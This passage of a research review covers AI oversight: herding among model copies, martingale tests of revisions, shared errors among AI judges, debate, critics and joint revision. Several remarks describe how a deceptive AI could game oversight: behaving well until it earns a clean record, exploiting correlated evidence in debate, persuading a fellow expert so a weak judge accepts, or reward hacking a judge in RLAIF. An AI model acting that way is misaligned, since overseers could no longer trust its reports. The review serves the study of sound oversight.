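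The researchers then used van de Rijt's test for self-correction, which compares the earlier and later halves of each sequence with independent choices. The human groups had moved closer to those choices in 15 of 16 cases. Some model groups moved closer and others moved further away, and the average change was close to zero when popular songs came first. The sequences may have been too short to show a recovery.

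More capable models herded less. When popular songs came first, the correlation between a model's score on a general index of ability and its distance from independent choices was -0.85. GPT-5's distance was close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times as large. But a model's groups did not always correct themselves, even when the model was less influenced by the crowd.

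The comparison with people is rough, because the models read lyrics while the people listened to music. The models also recommended songs instead of downloading them, and had to pick exactly four. They picked from the titles alone, which reveal little about the songs, so relying on the counts at that stage was reasonable. Letting each copy choose 12 titles instead of four reduced the herding. Hashemi and colleagues say that only a matched experiment with people could rule out these differences as the cause.

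The experiment also had no correct answers, and the models had no reward for accuracy. It shows that a long sequence of models can keep moving in the direction set by its early choices, but a model might be less likely to follow the others when it can check a claim itself.

### Testing revisions without knowing the answer

Researchers need the right answers to measure beneficial and harmful revision, but an overseer often does not have them. A test from probability theory can be applied without them.

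If a forecaster says that a strike is 70% likely but expects that after an hour of reading she will, on average, say 80%, she should already say 80%. Her reading may well change her mind, but she shouldn't be able to predict in which direction. Mathematicians call a sequence of estimates with this property a martingale. If someone can predict the direction of the next revision from the current estimate, the reviser is misusing evidence.

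He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a measurement. They record a model's belief before and after it reasons about each of many questions, and then fit a straight line:

change in belief = M × first belief + constant

A perfectly rational reasoner would have an M of zero. If M is positive, high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, so the model becomes more committed to whatever it first leaned towards. With an M of 0.1, for instance, a belief that starts at 90% might rise by 4 points while one that starts at 10% falls by 4.

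The researchers tested six models with three different instructions on three tasks: forecasting future events, judging contested opinions from an online forum, and deciding whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and estimated how strongly they believed each answer at each step. When a model reasoned alone, M was positive in 51 of 54 cases. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for contested opinions. These averages cover a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over several steps. Telling the models to think critically and challenge their own views barely changed the average.

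In forecasting, the set-ups with an M further from zero made worse predictions. This is evidence against a harmless explanation for a positive M, that the model's first estimate is too cautious and moving away from 50% makes it more accurate. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Set-ups with an M near zero scored slightly better than 0.25, and those with an M around 0.04 scored worse. This is a correlation across set-ups, and He and colleagues did not find it for the decisions about papers, where the "right" answer was itself a noisy human judgment.

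When two copies of a model argued opposite sides of a forecasting question, the predictable drift largely disappeared. M was negative in 12 of 18 cases and positive in six, and it never differed significantly from zero. On scientific papers, however, M was positive in all 18 cases even when two copies argued opposite sides.

An overseer could apply the same test to a chain, using only a record of each estimate before and after revision. A bad score would be a useful warning, but a good one would prove little, because a reviser that never changes an estimate has an M of exactly zero, and one that adds random noise to every estimate will also score close to zero.

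Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, use the same mathematics to explain why discussion among copies of a model often adds little. In their theory, each copy gives every possible answer a weight and picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to its weight. It then sees the other copies' answers and adds one to an answer's weight for every copy that chose it.

An urn behaves in the same way if it starts with six red balls and four blue ones, and each ball drawn at random is put back with another of the same colour. After one draw, the share of red balls rises to 7/11 with probability 0.6 or falls to 6/11 with probability 0.4, so on average it stays at 60%. If red is the correct answer, some groups will drift towards it and others away, but the average belief in the correct answer never improves. The same is true of equally informed revisers who see only the latest answer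 to a two-option question.

A martingale is a bad result in this test, although it was the ideal in the previous one. A forecaster who doesn't know the answer should not be able to predict her next revision, but an observer who knows the answer should expect good evidence to move her towards it. If she starts at 50% and receives evidence that is right 70% of the time, her belief in the correct answer will rise to 58% on average. In the theory of Choi and colleagues, the average stays at 50%, so the discussion contributes no useful information.

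Discussion can even make a later vote less accurate. Suppose five copies of a model each have a 60% chance of answering a two-option question correctly. If they answer independently, the majority is right 68% of the time. If they first talk until they all agree, and each copy's chance of being right stays at 60%, the majority is right only 60% of the time because the copies are all right or all wrong together.

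The experiments broadly fit the theory. Five copies of a small Qwen model answered questions from seven test sets. A single copy averaged 72.1%, and a vote over five independent answers reached 76.9%. When all five could read each other's answers, the vote was right 73.8% of the time after two rounds of discussion and 70.5% after five. Discussion beat the plain vote on some tests, including medical questions. On arithmetic, it did worse than the theory would suggest. The vote's accuracy fell from 99% to 67%, below the 81% that a single copy achieved.

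The theory assumes that copies count answers without weighing the reasons for them, so it can't rule out that good arguments sometimes help. It does imply that discussion is useful only if right answers tend to survive better than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tested this by preventing any copy that had reached the correct answer from changing it. Accuracy after five rounds rose to 82.9%, but this method requires knowing the correct answers in advance. They also tried two rules that don't. Under one, a copy kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. Under the other, each copy adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both rules improved on ordinary discussion, but neither averaged more than 76.3%, slightly less than a plain vote before any discussion.

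## Whether successive revisers make the same mistakes

Copies of one model may all overlook the same error, and so may different models or different people. How much each later reviser adds depends on whether they catch errors that earlier revisers missed.

### A blind spot covering one case in ten

Suppose five checkers each miss an error 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, all five miss it with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Now suppose a tenth of all errors are of a kind that none of them can see, perhaps because they all learned the same false fact. If they each independently miss one in nine of the other errors, each still misses 20% overall (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9). But all five now miss an error just over 10% of the time, more than 300 times as often as before.

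| Number of checkers | All miss the error, independent misses | All miss the error, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.002% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.000% |

Adding checkers brings the first figure closer to zero, but the second can never fall below 10%. A chain of revisers with this blind spot would likewise leave one error in ten uncorrected, however long the chain was.

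Testing two checkers on the same known errors would show that they tend to miss the same ones, because 11% of the errors would get past both, instead of the 4% expected if their misses were independent. Testing each checker separately would not show this, because each misses 20% of errors in either case.

Researchers often express this overlap as an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

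Here n is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. In the example ρ is 0.44, so five checkers count as 1.8 independent ones, and a million would count as only 2.25. The formula measures how much information the votes contain and does not predict how often the majority will be right.

### How often models share errors

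*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

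Random picking underestimates how often independent people would make the same mistake, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of the people who err and the other two attract 15% each, two people answering independently will choose the same wrong answer on about 54% of the questions they both get wrong. That makes the 60% less surprising, but an overseer still receives the same wrong answer twice.

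In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. They compared 130 models using a measure that allows for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

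Newer models share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better reply in each of 400 pairs for which the preferred reply was known.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
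| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| The six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Although GPT, Claude and Grok are leading models from three different companies, they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. They made only about 30 errors each, so the correlation between their errors, 0.56, is imprecise (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68). They shared errors about as much as the three Gemini models did.

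Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, whereas a simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns reached about 94%.

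Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the 51 items may be ambiguous sentences that the models read differently from most people. Any mistake that most of the human annotators shared also became the correct answer, which favors the annotators, who counted as 4.0 to 5.8 votes on three such tests. But the models also counted as only 2.0 votes when they compared pairs of replies, so the result does not depend on this kind of question.

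A vote can succeed despite shared errors. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that on open-ended problems, wrong answers may differ from one another while right ones match. If 40% of attempts reach the right number and the other 60% are split among twenty wrong ones, the right number can still win easily. Multiple-choice questions give wrong answers fewer options to spread across. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

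### Do mixed groups gain more from discussion?

If models that make different mistakes can correct each other, a mixed group should gain more from discussion than a group of copies of one model. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested this on 202 questions from a forecasting tournament. Three models each gave a probability, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. The group's answer was the median. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others were three copies of one of them. All three members received the same background information in half the conditions, and different parts of it in the rest.

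| Group and information | Log loss before | Log loss after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Mixed models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| One model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| One model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Log loss is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. Both kinds of mixed group improved by about 4%, and the groups of copies did not improve. The improvement is small, equivalent in the first row to raising the probability given to the true outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%.

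The result is also statistically fragile. Schneider and Schramm ran four main tests without correcting for the number of tests, and none reached the p-value below 0.0125 that a standard correction would require. They did not directly test whether mixed groups gained more than groups of copies. Based on their figures, that difference is about 2.5 standard errors when members had the same information and about 1.1 when they did not, if we treat the groups' results as independent. This evidence justifies running a larger experiment before relying on mixed groups.

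The experiment could not show whether pooling different evidence helps. The background information did not significantly improve the models' forecasts even before discussion, so the models may have had little useful evidence to share.

### How using an AI system can create a shared error

Revisers can also come to share errors because people learn from AI systems that learned from people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces one small bias from people to an AI system and back to people.

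Researchers showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. They then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgments. The network classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

A new group of 50 people first did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Then, for each set, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could change theirs. When the answers differed, they switched 33% of the time. Their first answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that set, also drifted, from 51% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61% in the last.

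The drift did not occur when people took the network's place. People who had studied the original answers said "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly more than the first group. Those who then worked with these people's answers stayed near 51%.

The network amplified the bias because the human answers were noisy. If a learner can't predict individual answers, it can still score slightly better than chance by always giving the more common one. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad". The network then answered "more sad" every time. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same small bias, it did not amplify the bias.

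What people believed about their partner also affected their answers. When the researchers told them that the network was another person, the share of "more sad" answers in the last block reached only 55%. In a separate task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while working with a biased one made their own estimates more biased. People underestimated how much the biased algorithm had influenced them.

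This complicates oversight schemes that ask people for a private judgment first, because the private judgments in the face experiment still showed bias that people had picked up from the network in earlier trials. Someone who has worked with an AI system for months may therefore share some of its errors before seeing its next answer. However, the faces were hard to judge and appeared only briefly, and the partner was a small network trained for this one task. People may be influenced less when they have time to think or can check the facts.

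Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for such an effect among forecasters on the website Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch. The forecasts moved towards those of language models, but no more than their movement towards the truth would explain. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule one out. The forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, which gave them less reason to defer to them.

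Spiro also reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but this figure overstates how much the models share. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who independently guessed about 50% on every question would therefore have almost perfectly correlated errors.

### Correlated evidence inside a debate

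Debate is supposed to expose errors that a vote would miss, but one version, prover-estimator debate, can rely on majority votes. An honest prover in this version needs a stable argument, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to make a fragile one stable by replacing each human judgment it needs with a majority vote over several pieces of supporting evidence. Their proof requires those pieces to be independent, and they warn that questioning the judge isn't enough to confirm this.

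In August 2026, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* worked out what happens if the pieces of evidence are not independent. Suppose each of eleven pieces has a 1% chance of misleading the judge. If they are independent, a majority misleads the judge less than once in a billion cases. If all eleven rest on one assumption that is false 1% of the time, a majority misleads the judge 1% of the time, and adding a thousand more pieces that rest on the same assumption would not help. Checking any single piece would show a 1% error rate in both cases.

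A smaller blind spot can do more damage than this case, which the note treats as the worst. A false assumption that undermines a random six of the eleven pieces is enough to swing the vote, and this can happen 1.8% of the time without raising any piece's error rate above 1%. The note's author says no specialist in debate has checked it.

The theorem assumes independence, so none of this contradicts it, but it does affect safety. The protocol normally rejects unstable arguments, but if correlated evidence makes one look stable, the judge could accept a false conclusion. The note suggests estimating the correlation from past debates and not relying on the vote if the correlation is too high, though a patient deceiver could behave well until it had built up a clean record.

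### When the human judges share the error

Debate is also vulnerable to consistent mistakes by its human judges. In a 2025 post for the UK government's AI Security Institute, Geoffrey Irving proposes requiring the honest side to win using only arguments that would survive such mistakes.

Suppose that people answer at most 5% of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. In a debate, Alice defends a claim, and her opponent, Bob, may replace the human answers to up to 5% of all possible questions with anything he likes. If there are 100 equally likely questions, he can replace five answers. An argument that depends on a single human answer then fails, but one backed by eleven answers survives if any six of them are enough to support it. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that withstands every such set of errors.

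The difficulty is deciding what the 5% is a percentage of. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but skilled debaters could steer every debate into that 1%. Developers can instead take the percentage over the questions that debates produce, but then they need to know how often people get those strange questions wrong.

A commenter on the post raises the opposite problem. If Bob sees the topic first, he can mark every question relevant to it, since these may be a tiny share of all possible questions, and Alice then can't prove even a true claim. It is also unclear how to choose the percentage without an answer key. One suggestion in the discussion is to compare ordinary human answers with those of larger expert teams. Another is to raise the percentage until the system stops being useful and then lower it slightly. This would show how much caution is possible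 in a useful system, but not whether that is enough.

### Different wording, different models or different evidence

Giving copies of a model different instructions is the easiest remedy, but it seems to help the least. Hossain and colleagues found that judges with the same style of prompt shared errors no more than judges with different styles. Kohli's panel stayed at 2.0 to 2.5 effective votes across three prompts and two randomness settings. In the Delphi panels of language models, changing the persona had little effect, while changing the underlying model mattered far more. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes are not much better, since the methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one.

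Different models help more, but models from different companies may not be different enough. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the errors of leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open models. Adding the small models to the six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the majority vote of this mixed panel was less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the small models were often wrong. The mixed panel did best on a second test, which asked which reply was safer and on which the leading models were much less accurate. A weak but different model may therefore be more useful for flagging possible errors than for voting or rewriting.

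Differences between models can also help in training. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' answers, the stronger models improved more if the two made different mistakes. This was a correlation, and differences in accuracy accounted for part of it.

A different source of evidence can catch errors that repeated rereading would miss. In the opening example, suppose one of the five checkers instead runs a test that also misses 20% of errors, but independently of the others' blind spot. All five then miss an error about 2% of the time instead of 10%. Even a test that misses half of all errors would bring the figure down to 5%, which a hundred more checkers of the original kind could not do. The test might involve running a program or finding the original document behind a historical claim. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*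 (2026) argues for examining the models' reasoning instead of counting their answers. That can expose a step the majority got wrong, but only if the auditor doesn't find the same step convincing.

An organiser can measure how much the revisers' mistakes overlap before relying on their corrections. If five revisers share the blind spot in the example, all five should miss about ten of 100 varied planted errors, whereas almost no error would get past all five if their mistakes were independent. This test only covers the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Organisers who share the revisers' blind spot will not think to plant errors that fall within it, and a deceptive system would have good reason to look for errors the test doesn't cover.

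## Whether criticism and debate help a weaker judge correct itself

People may recognise an error they overlooked once someone else points it out. Criticism might therefore help with shared errors, and with judges who start out believing something false. The judge in these experiments can only accept or reject an answer, or choose between two, whereas a reviser can rewrite it.

### Early experiments

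In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues found that criticism written by a language model helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries. Larger models wrote better criticism, but their own answers were harder to criticise. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues reported a similar benefit for computer code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that such critics can invent problems. A judge who believed every criticism would therefore reject some good answers.

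The first debate trials seemed to contradict each other. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that people judged more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues found the same with AI debaters in 2024, and more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. But in the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that judges often did about as well answering the question themselves as they did after a debate.

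The results depended largely on what the judge could see. In the trials by Michael and Khan, the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. If the question is why a character left town, a judge who can't see the story can only guess, and one genuine quotation may be enough to answer it. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer can leave that quotation out, but an opponent in a debate will supply it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that many errors in Michael's consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

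If the judge can already read the story, quoting it adds little, so a debate has to help the judge reason better to be useful. Kenton's 2024 trial included tasks of this kind, and much of AI oversight involves them too. An overseer may be able to read a whole proof or program and still not see what is wrong with it.

Consultancy can also be an easy baseline to beat. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael describes an early study in which an AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If a consultant argues for the right answer in half of all cases, a judge who believes it 90% of the time, whichever answer it argues for, will be right exactly half the time. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen and colleagues used a better-calibrated judge and trained models to debate. The judge became more accurate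 as the debaters grew stronger, and no other method in the study produced a similar significant improvement.

### People who start with a false belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) measured what people believed before they read a debate. It analysed responses from 507 people in five experiments on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements. For supersonic aircraft, the choices were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which limited an existing market, or that the government funded research on such flights and concluded they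 were not viable.

Some participants then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two specific statements, in three rounds of up to 100 words per side. Others questioned a single copy that defended one of the statements. Everyone then chose again.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028) among the 92 people who read a debate. Nineteen of the 54 who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and four of the 38 who had been right switched to the wrong one. Accuracy barely changed among the 80 people in the consultancy group, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Sixteen of the 39 who had been wrong switched to the right answer, but 18 of the 41 who had been right switched to the wrong one.

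Consultancy corrected wrong answers slightly more often than debate did (41% against 35%), but it changed right answers to wrong ones four times as often (44% against 11%). People tended to follow the consultant whichever side it took, whereas a debate gave them a reason to resist the false side.

Random changes of mind probably don't explain the improvement after debate. The group began with more wrong answers than right ones, so random changes would also have raised its accuracy, but only about 13 or 14 of the 23 changes would have been corrections, and 19 were. Still, the accuracy of 57.6% after debate is not much better than chance, since guessing on all 92 answers would score at least as high about 9% of the time.

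Debate helped people who started with a false general belief, but most of them still got the specific question wrong. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, while that of people with the correct general belief rose from 62% to 70%. With fewer than 50 people in each group, neither change was statistically significant on its own.

After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people about a different claim on the same topic, and they were right 58.4% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the 95% interval runs from 49% to 67%, so the participants may have been guessing.

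Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. Debate raised it from 58 to 68. An overseer who went by confidence alone would therefore trust the consultancy verdicts more. Within the debate experiments, however, confident verdicts were right more often. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of 85 or more. An organiser could act on those confident verdicts, but they made up only 28% of the total, and the rest would need to be checked again.

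### Panels of people

Carro and colleagues also formed 72 panels of three from people who had judged the same debate separately. The majority was right in 43.1% of panels before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result of any method they tried with people. After the debate, this weighting got two more of the 72 panels right than a simple majority did.

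Most of this gain came from the debate itself. In the three experiments that supplied the panel members, 59% of individuals were right after reading the debate. Three independent voters with that accuracy would reach a correct majority about 63% of the time, close to the panels' actual accuracy.

In another experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Like consultancy, discussion made people more confident (from 66 to 71) but not more accurate (63.0% before and 62.2% after).

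### AI models as judges

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. The table compares five commercial models with the human participants. The last two columns are calculated from the numbers of changed answers that Carro and colleagues report.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
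| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 18% | 10% |

Only the improvement in GPT-5.2 was statistically significant (p = 0.044). The fall in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy came close (p = 0.068).

Claude changed right answers to wrong ones at about the same rate as people did, yet debate lowered its accuracy and raised theirs. Claude began with nearly six right answers for every wrong one, so it had to correct 61% of its wrong answers to break even. People began with more wrong answers than right ones and had to correct only 7%. Human accuracy therefore rose partly because the questions chosen were ones on which people did badly.

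These models had probably seen many of the facts in training, so they had little to learn from debate. Carro and colleagues therefore also tested judges instructed to hold a general belief that was either true or false. When the belief was false, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20% after debate, but GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6%. The judges were told to answer from their assigned view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so some may only have been acting out that view.

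Three small open models judged less accurately after debate. The drop was significant for Gemma-3-4B, which fell from 72% to 48%. Gemma's judgments depended more on the order of the arguments than on their content. It was right 68% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 27% when it came second.

### When the minority is right

Carro and colleagues also had AI judges discuss each debate in panels of three or seven. They instructed a narrow majority of each panel to hold one general belief and the rest to hold the opposite belief. Some panels consisted entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Others mixed five models, and each judge had a different demographic profile.

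| Panel | Right minority judges who gave way | Wrong minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Given 100 right and 100 wrong minority answers, discussion in panels of seven copies would turn 17 of the right answers wrong and correct only 9 of the wrong ones. In mixed panels of seven, it would turn 11 wrong and correct 28. If judges gave way equally often whether they were right or wrong, the two numbers would be equal in each type of panel.

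Other experiments had shown that models conform to a majority of their peers. In the uniform panels, conformity seemed to favour the wrong side. In panels of three copies, minority judges who were right gave way more often than those who were wrong, even though they were more confident. Carro and colleagues suggest that the false arguments may have been more persuasive, or that the false beliefs took a firmer hold. The pattern reversed in panels of seven, and of the tests comparing right and wrong minorities, only the one for this reversal was statistically significant.

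Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies. Members of the mixed panels differed in both model and profile, so the experiment can't show which made the difference. Earlier work with Delphi panels suggests that the different models did.

Requiring panels of three copies to reach a consensus clearly reduced their accuracy, from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the loss came from panels whose majority had started with the correct belief.

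### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues investigated when a critic helps a weak judge. In their version of debate, a model solves a problem and argues for its solution. A second copy of the model then agrees or disagrees with the solution and gives reasons, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. In the baseline, the judge sees only the first copy's solution and argument. Neither copy has to defend an answer it judges to be wrong, which removes one reason consultancy did badly in earlier trials.

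The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. The judge could see each problem and its proposed solution in full. The researchers scored judges separately on recognising right and wrong solutions, then averaged the two scores, a measure called macro-F1. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge who approves everything is correct 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 41%.

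The last two columns of the table show how often the judge worked through the problem for itself, in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Author and critic | Judge | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
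| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | -0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism it received. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critic to rely on.

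This hypothesis fits the data, but five pairings are too few to establish it as a rule. The three successful pairings also used the more capable models, so some other ability could be responsible. *When does debate help a weak judge*, the researchers' summary of the work, reports that judges tended to start checking criticism as they became more capable. The gain also depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

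When the critics helped, they mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. This is especially useful in training, because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce more of them. Most of the critics' own mistakes were approving wrong solutions, and they seldom invented faults in correct ones.

Judges that benefited scored within three points of their critics, so a judge is unlikely to do much better than its critic. A critic that is a copy of the model that wrote the answer may miss the same flaw, and the judge will then see two models support a wrong answer.

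Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later rebuttals, judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict as they had with them 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming problems, adding a critic helped judges more than adding a second independent author, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain there.

### Letting the experts change their minds

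Debaters have to keep defending their answers even if they come to believe that the other side is right. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets them change their answers. Two expert models first answer a question separately. Each then reads the other's argument, identifies the specific point where they disagree, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weaker model reads the whole exchange and gives the final answer.

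This is the most direct test of joint revision against debate. It used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two experts had been right. One pair of experts was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The judges also answered under three comparison conditions: alone, after a five-turn debate between experts who could not change sides, and after reading arguments from two experts who never saw each other's.

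| How the judge decided | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| After debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| After two separate arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| After joint revision | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| (Better expert's first answer) | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Joint revision beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of experts, judge and question set, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of them. But debate was a weak baseline because it gave the judges almost no help in choosing between the two experts' answers. They were right about as often as if they had picked at random, which would have made them right half the time.

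Joint revision did less well against the other baselines. Always accepting the better expert's first answer would have been slightly more accurate on average, though an organiser would have to know which expert was better. With GPT-4o and Claude, joint revision also did worse than two separate arguments. The gap was widest on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest set, where judges were right 38% of the time after joint revision and 57% after reading separate arguments. On those questions, the experts usually persuaded each other to accept the wrong answer.

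How readily each expert switched answers seems to explain some of this. GPT-4o adopted the other expert's answer in 86% of its decisions, whether that answer was right or wrong, and Claude did so in 46%, so the pair's final answer depended mostly on Claude.

Jiang and colleagues also ran a version in which each expert had been right on about half of the questions, so always trusting the same expert would score about 50%. Averaged over all 12 combinations, joint revision scored 59% and debate 42%. Right answers therefore had some advantage when the experts compared their reasoning, and the gain in the main experiment did not come only from deferring to the stronger model.

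The weak judge contributed very little to these results. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the experts reached agreement on 607 questions, and the judge accepted their answer on 605 of them. So the comparison is between two stronger models settling a question themselves and a weak judge settling it for them. With stronger judges, joint revision lost its advantage, and debate did about three points better.

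The design also assumes that both experts are honest. A deceptive expert would only have to persuade the other, because the judge almost always accepts what they agree on. The researchers kept only questions on which the experts disagreed, so they left out every case in which both had made the same mistake.

### Training a model against a critic

In the three 2026 trials described so far, the debaters were models that had already been trained and were following instructions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a model learns from the judge's verdicts. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the judge makes predictable mistakes, the model learns to exploit them, which is called reward hacking.

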